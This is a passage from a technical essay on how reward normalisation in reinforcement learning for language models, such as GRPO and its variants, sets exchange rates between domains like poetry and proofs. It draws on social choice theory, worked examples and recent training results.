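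The exchange rate doesn't always need to be exact, either. In Sen's example of Nero and the fire of Rome, we can conclude that the other Romans lost more in total than Nero gained without a precise unit of welfare. B's extra poem mark outweighs A's extra 0.1 in proof rate whenever a mark is worth more than 0.1 in proof rate, so a rough range for the exchange rate can be enough to choose between them, as it was earlier for some pairs of a poem and a proof.

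### Arrow's theorem and multi-task benchmarks

The first row of the table is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, which applies to any rule that uses only each domain's ranking of the policies. Multi-task benchmarks often combine results this way. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. Some benchmarks rank models by *win rate*, the share of its comparisons with other models that a model wins. This rule violates Arrow's condition that the order of two models should depend only on their own results.

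In an example based on theirs, three models are ranked on nine tasks. From best to worst, the order is 1-2-3 on four tasks, 2-3-1 on three, and 3-1-2 on two. Models 1 and 2 each win ten pairwise comparisons, and model 3 wins seven. A fourth model is then added, which ranks between models 2 and 3 on the first four tasks and the next three, and last on the remaining two. Model 1 beats it six times and model 2 beats it nine times, so model 2 now leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of the original three is the same on every task.

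Voting theorists call this kind of rule the Borda count. It gives the lowest-ranked candidate 0, the next 1, and so on. Roberts interprets these scores as a guess at the missing unit, since without other information each step in a ranking might as well be worth the same. The fourth model changed the guess because it ranked between models 2 and 1 on three tasks, which made the gap between them look larger.

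Majority voting between each pair of models avoids this dependence but can produce cycles. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated accuracy, speed and output length as voters. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They searched through triples of measures and found cycles like this in 51 of 57 subjects. This shows how easily cycles can occur, but not how often they affect a benchmark whose measures were already chosen.

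The cycles disappear if the rankings have the right structure, such as *single-peakedness*, which means that the models can be put in a line so that each measure's ranking falls steadily on either side of its top model. Single-peakedness held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues checked. Perhaps policies could form a line from the most poetic to the most mathematical, with the best policies for essays and code in between. Majority voting would then give a consistent ranking without any units. But it would count a tiny lead in one domain as equal to an enormous lead in another, and with only poems and proofs it would tie every pair on which the two domains disagree, including A and B.

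Arrow's theorem doesn't cover benchmarks that average the scores themselves, which is the usual method. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes averaging as following "unspoken utilitarian principles" and proposes voting rules instead. An average satisfies Arrow's other conditions by using the sizes of the scores, not just their order, so the scores need a common unit.

Zhang and Hardt tested how much that unit matters. They simulated replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones. On average, this moves every model's score towards the score for guessing and shrinks all the gaps between models by the same factor. That amounts to changing the task's unit and offset, so it shouldn't change which model is better at the task. They then used an algorithm to search for the mix of noise across tasks that would change the overall ranking most.

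The Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six different tasks, was among the most sensitive to label noise. Even with at least half of each task's labels intact, some model could move by 45% of the length of the ranking. Across seven benchmarks that average scores, the more differently the tasks ranked the models, the more the overall ranking depended on the noise, with a correlation of 0.96 on one measure of ranking change and 0.77 on another. These are worst cases, since real marking scales aren't chosen to change the ranking as much as possible. But models' rankings on poems and proofs probably differ more than their rankings on most tasks within a benchmark, so the choice of unit should matter more for poems and proofs.

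### A weighted sum without the weights

Another argument for weighted sums starts from gambles, such as tossing a coin to decide which of two policies to release. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what is now known as his aggregation theorem. Applied to domains, it makes three assumptions:

- Each domain's score for a gamble is the average of its scores for the possible outcomes.
- The overall value of a gamble is likewise the average of the overall values of its outcomes.
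- If two gambles are equally good in every domain, they are equally good overall.

By the third assumption, overall value depends only on the domain scores, so we can write it as F(poems, proofs). A coin toss between two policies averages their scores in each domain and also averages their overall values. F of the averaged scores must therefore equal the average of the two overall values, and this holds for every pair of policies only if F is a weighted sum plus a constant. If a gain in one domain without a loss elsewhere is always an improvement, all the weights are positive.

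The product of the two averages breaks the second assumption. For example, two policies that score (9, 0.1) and (1, 0.9) each have a product of 0.9, but choosing between them by coin toss gives averages of (5, 0.5) and a product of 2.5. The toss therefore scores higher than either policy, even though it always leads to releasing one of them. Critics of Harsanyi defend preferring a toss when people are competing for a scarce good, because it gives each person a fair chance. Poems and proofs have no claim to a fair chance, so this defense could apply only to the people who want them, who might have such a claim.

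The first assumption is a strong requirement on a judge's marks. If the best and worst poems score 10 and 0, a poem marked 6 must be exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best poem and a 40% chance of the worst. AI judges aren't instructed to give marks with that property. If the marks lack it, the theorem still gives a weighted sum, but of some unknown transformation of the marks.

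Even with suitable marks, the theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying all the poem marks by ten and dividing their weight by ten gives the same overall ranking, so a weight means something only once the unit of the marks is fixed. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, revive an 1881 proposal to use the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit, and to count it equally for everyone. For poems and proofs, this would reward whatever readers notice easily. Using agreement between judges as the unit has the same problem.

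### Should every domain have the same variance?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord (2020) address the same problem in moral philosophy, where a person may be unsure which of several moral theories is true and the theories may share no unit. They argue for rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance across the options, so that each theory has equal influence. For domains, this means dividing every score by the standard deviation of that domain's scores across the candidate policies.

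One way to define "equal say" is to give every policy the same chance of release, then shift those chances towards the policies that score well in a given domain, with the same limit for every domain on the sum of the squared changes. The expected score in a domain rises most when each policy's chance changes in proportion to how far its score is above or below the domain's mean. The resulting gain is proportional to the standard deviation of the domain's scores, so if the standard deviations are equal, the same limit allows the same gain in every domain. Equalizing the range between the best and worst scores would instead make the unit depend on only two extreme policies.

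The main objection is that the unit now depends on which policies are compared. If there are only two, such as A and B, and each leads in one domain, then each is one standard deviation above the mean where it leads and one below where it trails, so they tie however large or small the leads are.

Adding a bad model breaks the tie. Suppose model C scores 2 on poems and 0.55 on proofs, which is worse than A in both domains. Its low poem score widens the spread of poem scores, so each poem point counts for less, and A's total becomes 1.69 against −0.30 for B. If the third model is instead D, which scores 6.5 on poems and 0.1 on proofs, it is worse than B in both domains, and A's total becomes −0.30 against 1.69 for B. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on whether C or D is included, though nobody would release either. A fixed reference set of models would prevent such reversals, but someone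 would have to choose the set, and that choice would determine the exchange rate between poem and proof scores.

Equal influence may also be the wrong aim. If all the candidates write poems of nearly the same quality, with average scores from 7.9 to 8.1, equalizing the variances makes that small difference count as much as the difference between proving almost nothing and proving almost everything. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose their method for theories with no common unit. A developer who knows something about the relative value of poems and proofs would discard that knowledge by using the method.

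Engineers have reached the same method while trying to combine several rewards for one response. In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model on mathematics, code, instruction following and general writing. Each piece of writing received separate rewards for its length, match to a rubric and score from a reward model. They write each reward as μ + σz, where μ is its mean, σ its standard deviation, and z the standardized reward. Adding the rewards gives Σμ + Σσz. Training subtracts the average, which cancels the means, so each standardized reward is weighted by its standard deviation.

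Their measure of how well a method combines rewards is highest when these weights are equal. With two uncorrelated rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, plain addition scores 0.60 out of 1. This is a good measure if the developer wants equal influence, but it can't show that the developer should. Bai and colleagues also correct for correlation, because two rewards that track the same quality would count it twice. (The next section turns to GRPO, which divides by a standard deviation within each prompt.)

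### What the reward hypothesis requires

So far the question has been how to combine scores that already exist. The *reward hypothesis*, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed, is more general. It holds that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories, meaning sequences of events and actions, and among gambles over histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

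- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes their order.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends only on t.

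The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility for each whole history. The fifth allows that utility to be built up from rewards for single steps. If u is the utility, r the reward and h the rest of the history, then

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The fifth axiom hardly matters when a model writes one poem or one proof and the episode ends, but it can fail in a long conversation. Suppose a poem at the start halves the value of a later proof but doesn't change the value of a later computer program. Then no single factor describes the poem's effect on both. Bowling and colleagues note that some of these failures disappear if the reward can depend on a fuller record of past events. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) handles other failures by giving the agent a second signal that multiplies later rewards.

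The theorem also fixes the reward up to a positive scale factor, so it determines the ratio between the reward for a poem and the reward for a proof. But it only derives this ratio from the developer's preferences, which must already settle it to satisfy completeness and continuity. For example, if a poem ranks between a worthless proof and a valid one, there must be a chance of getting the valid proof that the developer considers exactly as good as having the poem.

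*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can't encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. If a poem and a proof can't be ranked, completeness fails. If no gain in poems could make up for even the smallest loss in proofs, continuity fails. Vamplew and colleagues give such strict priority as an example of a goal that no single number can represent. In practice, a large weight on proofs can approximate it. If the developer measures proof rates on 1,000 problems, the smallest possible difference is 0.001. With poems marked out of 10, any proof weight above 10,000 makes that difference outweigh the whole range of poem marks.

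A minimum standard conflicts with independence. Under the earlier goal of maximizing proofs while keeping the average poem mark at 6 or above, policy Z is better than Y, because Y's poems average only 5. Mixing each of them with policy X by a coin toss reverses this order if the standard applies to the average over the toss. Z with X averages 7.75 on poems and 0.375 on proofs, while Y with X averages 7 and 0.55. Both mixtures meet the standard, and the one with Y has more valid proofs. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such goals fall outside the hypothesis.

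The developer with a minimum standard may not have made a mistake. Someone who will release a single model could apply the standard to that model rather than to an average over a coin toss. The reversal would then disappear, but continuity would still fail, because the developer would reject any gamble that risks a model below the standard, however small the risk.

### Is a single reward enough?

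In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximizing one reward in a rich environment. They distinguish this claim about abilities from the reward hypothesis. A kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness, for example, would need perception to find dirty utensils, memory to know where they belong, and perhaps language to persuade children to make less mess. Nobody would have to reward these abilities separately or decide how much each one is worth.

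An assistant rewarded only when its users return might likewise have to learn to write both poems and proofs. The exchange rate between them would depend on how much each helps bring users back. The developer avoids adding a poem score to a proof score only by choosing a goal that covers both. A different goal, such as users' exam results, would give a different exchange rate. The hypothesis is about which abilities can emerge, so even if it is true, it gives no reason to prefer one of these goals to the other.

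Silver and colleagues add that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a weighted combination may fail to represent what people want, as policy Z illustrates. Their argument applies more to weighted sums of the existing scores than to scalar rewards in general. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* points out that a reward of +1 for every action a chosen policy would take, and −1 for any other, makes that policy the best. This works for any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. If Z is such a policy, some scalar reward favors it, but a developer would need to know what Z would do before writing that reward.

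Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a single reward is a special case of a list of rewards, one with a single entry. A method that works for lists therefore also works for single rewards, but not the reverse. For this reason, they recommend keeping the rewards separate during training and letting the agent learn about several trade-offs at once, so that it can switch to another if priorities change without starting again. An agent that received only the combined reward can't do this, because a total of 7.5 could have come from a poem average of 7 and a proof rate of 0.5, or from 6.9 and 0.6.

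## What exchange rate does reward normalisation set between domains?

A weighted sum needs a unit of score for each domain. Developers often leave the choice of units to the training algorithm, which rescales rewards automatically and so sets the exchange rate between domains.

### Clipping and PopArt

Reward normalisation is older than language models. In the 2010s, researchers trained agents on dozens of Atari video games that award points on very different scales. The best-known early agent, DQN, used *reward clipping*, which counts any reward above 1 as 1 and any reward below −1 as −1. According to *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), clipping became standard for Atari agents. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that in many algorithms the size of an update grows in proportion to the rewards, so clipping makes updates more comparable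 across games.

Clipping can also train the agent for the wrong goal. If a game gives 10 points for one target and 500 for another, both become worth 1, and the agent has no reason to prefer the second. The poem marks from the first section (5, 6, 8 and 5) would all become 1, removing any difference between the poems the judge rated higher and lower.

PopArt, the method introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), rescales returns (the rewards the agent goes on to collect) instead of clipping rewards. It keeps running estimates of the returns' mean and standard deviation and uses them to normalise the values the network learns to predict. Whenever the estimates change, PopArt also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same in the game's own points. Within a game, the 500-point target is still worth fifty 10-point targets. Between games,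 dividing by the standard deviation sets an exchange rate. A point in a game whose returns have a standard deviation of 1,000 counts a thousandth as much as a point in a game where it is 1.

### Dividing by a group's standard deviation

GRPO applies the same idea to a much smaller sample, the responses to one prompt. The table uses the earlier batch of four poems and four proofs.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Standard deviation |
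|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, mark minus mean | −1 | 0 | +2 | −1 | 1.22 |
| Poem, after division | −0.82 | 0 | +1.63 | −0.82 | 1 |
| Proof, mark minus mean | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| Proof, after division | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1 |

The best poem's multiplier was 2.7 times the valid proof's before dividing by the standard deviation, and is slightly smaller than the proof's afterwards. If the judge marked out of 1 or out of 100 instead, the marks and their standard deviation would change by the same factor, so the advantages would not change. This is why *REGEN*, whose mathematics and code rewards have different ranges, describes normalized advantages as a "unified, scale-invariant learning signal".

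Normalisation removes the effect of the marking scale but still sets an exchange rate. Dividing the poem's mark by 1.22 and the proof's score by 0.43 gives a poem mark a weight of 0.82 and the proof's success rate a weight of 2.31. For this batch, one more mark on the poem adds as much reward as raising the success rate by 0.35. With the raw scores, it added as much as raising the rate by 1, from never writing a valid proof to always writing one.

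After the division, the squared advantages in a group of four always add up to four, however much or little the responses differ. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) draws out a consequence: if one response scores a tiny amount above the others, which all tie, it gets the same advantage as a single right answer among wrong ones. Poems marked 6, 6, 6 and 6.1 would give the last poem an advantage of 1.73, as much as the only valid proof. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would keep the difference small. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which dampens the effect only for differences of about that size.)

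A domain's influence also depends on how many of its groups are tied, because a group whose answers all get the same score has no effect on the policy. Suppose half the prompts ask for proofs and half for poems, 5% of proofs are valid, and no group of poems is tied. Poems then make up 84% of the groups that affect the policy. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards tied groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. The poems' share stays at 84% if the replacements come from the whole mix, but falls to 50% if a developer replaces each tied proof group with an untied one.

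### The curve that training climbs

For right-or-wrong rewards, we can work out exactly what the division does to the objective. Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt. In a large group, the mean reward is close to p and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). Without the division, the average update follows the gradient of p. With it, the update follows

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

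because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts, while Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, maximizes the average of p. Bay and Yearick, who credit this large-group result to earlier work, add an exact version for small groups. When k of G answers are right, let σ be the standard deviation √(k(G − k))/G. The update always points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, and its length is proportional to σ under GRPO and to σ² under Dr. GRPO.

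GRPO weights a small rise in the success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05. Going from 5% to 15% adds 0.34 to GRPO's objective and going from 50% to 60% adds 0.20, while Dr. GRPO counts both as 0.1. If a policy solves 5% of its proofs and 50% of its logic puzzles, a small rise in the proof rate counts 2.3 times as much as an equal rise in the puzzle rate. The weight is symmetric around p = 0.5, so problems that the policy already solves 95% of the time get the same extra weight as those it solves 5% of the time, where a developer might welcome it.

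Small groups weaken the effect, since a group of eight often contains no right answer to a hard problem. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight produces 54% of the large-group update at p = 0.05, compared with 93% at p = 0.5. This reduces the ratio from 2.3 to about 1.3.

They also measured the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. With large groups, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. With groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. In a simulated training run, the hardest quarter of the problems reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. However, each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so progress on hard problems did not slow progress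 on the others. In a language model, extra weight on one domain can slow progress on another.

### A rate that moves during training

The exchange rate changes as the policy learns, because the success rate on proofs and the spread of the judge's marks on poems both change. The table shows an invented run in which proofs improve and the poems become more alike. The last column is the standard deviation for proofs divided by the standard deviation for poems, where the standard deviation for proofs is √(p(1 − p)) and p is the success rate.

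| Stage | Proof success rate | Standard deviation of poem marks | Rise in proof rate that offsets one poem mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Late | 0.90 | 0.3 | 1.00 |

A poem mark becomes almost seven times as valuable relative to the proof rate, even though nobody has changed the settings or their opinion of poems. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes the underlying feedback, in which the model's own updates and the trainer's sampling of prompts both change the distribution of rewards over prompts.

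If all the domains have right-or-wrong rewards, the changing weights are the slopes of one fixed curve, 2 arcsin √p, so training still has a fixed objective. With judge marks, the spread can change while the average stays the same, so in general no fixed function of the average mark has slopes that match the weights. Training might then have no fixed objective and repeat the magazine editor's losing swaps. This is a theoretical possibility, and a developer could watch for it by recording the standard deviations and testing saved versions of the policy on fixed prompts.

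### When the poems are about equally good

Dividing by a small standard deviation also enlarges the judge's errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a reward as true quality plus random error, so the variance of a group's rewards is roughly the variance in quality plus the variance of the error.

Suppose the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 marks. If the quality of the poems for one prompt has a standard deviation of 1.2, error accounts for 6% of the variance in their marks. For a second prompt, the policy writes four nearly equivalent poems, whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, and error accounts for 90% of the variance. Without dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's marks, the squared advantages for the second prompt would total about a fifteenth of those for the first. With the division, the two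 totals are equal, so training gives differences in marks that are mostly error as much weight as differences that mostly reflect quality.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in a prompt's estimated gradient under this kind of division. For a given noise level, the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards and to the number of responses, so a prompt with a tenth of the variance would need ten times as many responses to reach the same bound.

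A verifier that makes no mistakes avoids the problem, but only if nothing else contributes to the reward. If a developer adds a bonus of 0.01 for neat formatting, a group of four invalid proofs, one of them neat, gets rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.01. The neat proof's advantage is 1.73, the same as if it had been the only valid proof in the group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports severe damage of this kind in agents that rarely succeed at long tasks. When every attempt fails, all the variance comes from a tiny auxiliary reward, and in the paper's experiments, dividing by the standard deviation was enough on its own to turn harmless results into catastrophic ones.

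*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* tested removing the division when training an 8-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts with a reward model. The model's win rate on a creative-writing test was 61.1% with the division and 68.1% without it, although the error ranges overlap slightly. A second version, which also rewarded responses for using different phrases from one another, gained 6.6 points. A third, which rewarded them for differing in meaning, lost 0.9 points on creative writing but improved on a general test. In mathematics experiments with a verifier, removing the division made little difference. Because the writing and mathematics runs were separate, they show how noise harms writing but not how the division affects the balance between the two.

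### One denominator per prompt or one per domain

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation reduces the noise but lets each task's marking scale affect its weight again. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OneThinker*, found problems with both methods when they trained one model on a wide range of image and video tasks. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation gives prompts of medium difficulty too little weight within a task. Without the division, tasks with all-or-nothing rewards, such as mathematics, dominate those whose rewards vary within a narrow range, such as drawing a box around an object.

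Their remedy is to divide all of a task's advantages by the same standard deviation. The trainer calculates this from moving averages of the task's rewards and squared rewards, to which each new batch contributes 1%. The table gives average scores for the three methods.

| Task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | One denominator per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Locating events in time | 46.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
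| Locating objects in images | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Locating objects in time and space | 34.5 | 34.0 | 38.1 |
| Tracking objects | 65.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Outlining objects | 62.3 | 61.2 | 64.2 |

The new method did best in all six rows, so a developer can prefer it without an exchange rate. But the results only partly fit the diagnosis. If leaving out the division had held back learning on the tasks with narrow rewards, Dr. GRPO should have trailed GRPO in the last five rows, but it was ahead in two of them.

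Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, describe the same dilemma for nine long-document tasks, each with its own measure of success. They calculated the average size of the advantages in each task, then divided the standard deviation of these nine averages by their mean. This ratio was 0.54 when the advantages had no denominator, 0.34 with GRPO's denominator for each prompt, and 0.18 with one denominator for each task.

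They combined this with a second step that gives extra weight to rare successes on hard prompts. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with both steps averaged 63.0 on six tests, compared with 62.2 for GRPO. It gained 4.5 points on questions that draw on many documents and lost 2.0 on a retrieval test. The experiment changed both steps at once, so it can't show how much the common denominator helped. The average also fell below GRPO's at either extreme of a setting in the second step that controls how the method estimates difficulty.

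The exchange rate depends on how a task's standard deviation is calculated. Lv and colleagues calculate the reward variance within each prompt's group, average these variances, and take the square root. Feng and colleagues use the standard deviation of all the task's rewards together, which also includes differences between prompts. If the policy solves half the proof problems 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, the first method gives 0.3 and the second 0.5, so proofs would have two thirds more weight under the first.

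With a reward model, the second method can also let an offset that should have no effect change the size of the advantages. Suppose the reward model happens to score all the responses to half of the poem prompts 10 points higher, and the prompts' averages are otherwise equal. If the marks within each group have a standard deviation of 1.22, the standard deviation of all the poem marks rises from 1.22 to 5.15, and every poem advantage shrinks to about a quarter of its size.

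The mix of prompts also matters. In Lv and colleagues' data, 34.4% of the prompts test exact retrieval of a fact and 0.5% ask for a summary. Even if all the advantages were the same size, 66 times as many retrieval prompts as summary prompts would contribute to policy updates.

Other developers use similar methods. *ReCal* (Yu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each data set separately when training a model to route questions to other models. It also multiplies each group's advantages by a factor that grows with the spread of the group's rewards, which partly reverses the extra weight GRPO gives to groups whose rewards vary little. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) rescales each domain's training signal when a model learns from several teacher models.

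### Several rewards on one response

In the cases discussed so far, normalization changes how hard training pushes on poems and on proofs, but not which poem it favors. When one response receives several rewards, normalization can also change which poem training favors. Bai and colleagues' derivation in the previous section showed that adding the raw rewards weights each one in proportion to its standard deviation.

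Suppose a judge gives each of four poems a mark out of ten for imagery, and a program checks whether the metre is correct. GRPO adds the two rewards and then normalises the sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward within the group before adding them.

| | Poem 1 | Poem 2 | Poem 3 | Poem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery, out of 10 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Correct metre, 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
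| Advantage, rewards added first | −0.90 | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 |
| Advantage, rewards normalized first | −0.24 | +0.58 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

With the raw sum, training strongly favours the third poem, which has the best imagery but doesn't scan. If each reward is normalised first, that poem gets a slightly negative advantage, and training favours the second poem. Neither result follows from the nature of poetry. The raw sum makes a fault in the metre worth one mark of imagery, and normalisation makes it worth 2.8 marks, because that is the ratio of the two rewards' standard deviations in this group.

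Liu and colleagues argue for their method on the grounds that GRPO loses information. With two responses and two right-or-wrong rewards, if one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Their method gives 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. In training on competition mathematics with a reward for short answers, it raised accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3% with one model and 2.3% with another. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, use the same method to reward both accuracy and speed, because a correctness reward of −1 or 1 would otherwise outweigh small differences in speed.

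Putting rewards on the same scale doesn't guarantee that a developer's weights will have the intended effect. Liu and colleagues found that if one reward is much easier to earn, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. They recommend giving the easy reward only when the response reaches a threshold on the hard one, for instance rewarding brevity only in correct answers. This replaces the exchange rate with a condition, so brevity can't make up for a wrong answer.

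Bai and colleagues found that one extreme score can still dominate a group in GDPO. Their method, RDPO, deals first with this and then with the correlations between rewards:

1. It sorts a group's scores on one reward, shrinks the largest gaps between neighbors with a logarithm, and spreads the scores over a bell curve in proportion to the new gaps.
2. It transforms the rewards for each kind of task so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then adds them. Because the correlations shift as the policy learns, the trainer keeps updating its estimate of them.

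The table gives results for the model they trained on several kinds of task at once, LongCat-Flash from the company Meituan.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (WritingBench) | 83.2 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 70.6 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 86.3 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.3 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| Code (HumanEval+) | 92.7 | 89.0 | 91.5 |
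| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 63.1 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| Code (FullStackBench) | 65.1 | 67.2 | 66.5 |

RDPO beat GRPO on every test here except FullStackBench, and its gains were by far the largest in writing. In a trial on a smaller model from the same family, however, the creative-writing score fell from 30.1 before training to 26.1 with GRPO, 24.0 with GDPO and 21.5 with RDPO, while the HumanEval+ score for code rose from 82.9 to 85.4 with RDPO. Whether RDPO was the best choice for the small model depends on how large a gain in code would make up for scoring 4.6 points lower than GRPO in creative writing, which the method does not specify.

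RDPO equalises the rewards within each kind of task but does not equalise the tasks with each other. Bai and colleagues give each piece of writing three rewards and each mathematical answer two. If the rewards are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the sum of three has a standard deviation √(3/2) times that of the sum of two, about 22% larger. The final step divides all the advantages in the batch by one number, which leaves that ratio unchanged. Adding a third criterion to the writing rewards therefore increases the influence of writing relative to mathematics, regardless of what the criterion measures.

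### Equal influence is also an exchange rate

All these methods equalize the variance of the advantages within a prompt, within a task or for each reward. Equal variance doesn't measure worth, and it doesn't guarantee equal influence on training either, since Wu and colleagues found that the same advantage can produce much larger gradients in one task than in another. Giving each domain the same variance can be defended ethically when no common unit exists, but a developer who does so is still deciding that a typical difference between two of the policy's poems matters as much as a typical difference between two of its proofs.

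Normalization makes it harder for a developer to maintain a chosen exchange rate. Suppose one poem mark should count as much as a rise of 0.1 in the proof rate. Without normalization, the developer multiplies the poem marks by 0.1 and leaves the proof scores unchanged. If each domain's rewards are divided by their standard deviation, the correct weight for the poem advantages is 0.1 times the ratio of the poem standard deviation to the proof standard deviation. In the invented run above, that weight would have to fall from 0.69 early in training to 0.10 at the end to keep the exchange rate constant.

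A developer without such an opinion could measure the standard deviation of each domain's rewards once, before training, and divide by that number throughout. This would remove the effect of the marking scale and stop the drift, but the exchange rate would still depend on how much the initial policy's poems varied in reward.

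## What happens when one model must trade one domain against another?

Adding scores always sets an exchange rate between domains, but training forces a trade only if improving one domain makes another worse. Training on code might also improve a model's proofs, and training on poems might leave them unchanged. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, training on one domain improved another, harmed it or had no effect, and the results sometimes differed for the same pair of domains.

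### Four domains, one after another

Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order, with 5,120 prompts for each. Each stage ran until the model stopped improving, and they kept the version that did best on validation questions from that stage's domain. The table gives results on separate tests. In the first three rows, a point is one percentage point of accuracy. In the writing row, it is a point on an AI judge's scale.

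| | Start | After code | After mathematics | After question answering | After writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.19 | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 |
| Code | 29.57 | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 |
| Question answering | 60.64 | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 |
| Creative writing | 82.44 | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 |
| Average | 53.96 | 63.90 | 64.79 | 63.76 | 64.25 |

Each training stage improved its own domain, but the math score later fell by 8.83 points, more than a third of what it had gained. About three quarters of that loss (6.59 points) came during training on question answering, and the remaining 2.24 points came during training on creative writing. When the researchers trained a mathematics specialist directly on writing, with no question answering in between, this did not lower its math score, which went from 66.84 to 67.16.

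Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be chance. The same large model scored the writing in training and in the final test, so part of the writing gain may reflect that model's biases. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on a Phi model, where question answering lowered the math score much less, from 48.14 to 47.56.

### Damage without conflicting gradients

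The usual explanation for such losses is that two domains pull the parameters in opposite directions. This is measured by the cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A small training step for one domain helps the other if the cosine is positive and harms it if the cosine is negative. During joint training, Ding and colleagues found a cosine close to zero between mathematics and question answering, which suggests that training on either should have little effect on the other.

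A cosine near zero can result from opposing effects that cancel out. In Yu and colleagues' five-domain experiments, prompts had sizeable helpful and harmful effects on each other, but these summed to nearly zero. Ding and colleagues likewise found that the gradients for mathematics and question answering consistently opposed each other in some parts of the network and agreed in others.

Gradients also describe only small steps. Let δ be the whole change that question answering made to the parameters. The resulting change in the mathematics loss, the quantity that training on mathematics lowers, is

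g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of that loss at the end of the mathematics stage and H is its curvature, averaged along the path of the change. If the model had almost stopped improving at mathematics, g is close to zero and so is the first term. The second term can still be large. Along a direction with curvature k, moving a distance d raises the loss by ½kd², so a move of 0.1 adds 0.005 if k is 1 and 0.5 if k is 100. A small change in a sensitive direction can therefore do a lot of damage even though the gradients showed no conflict.

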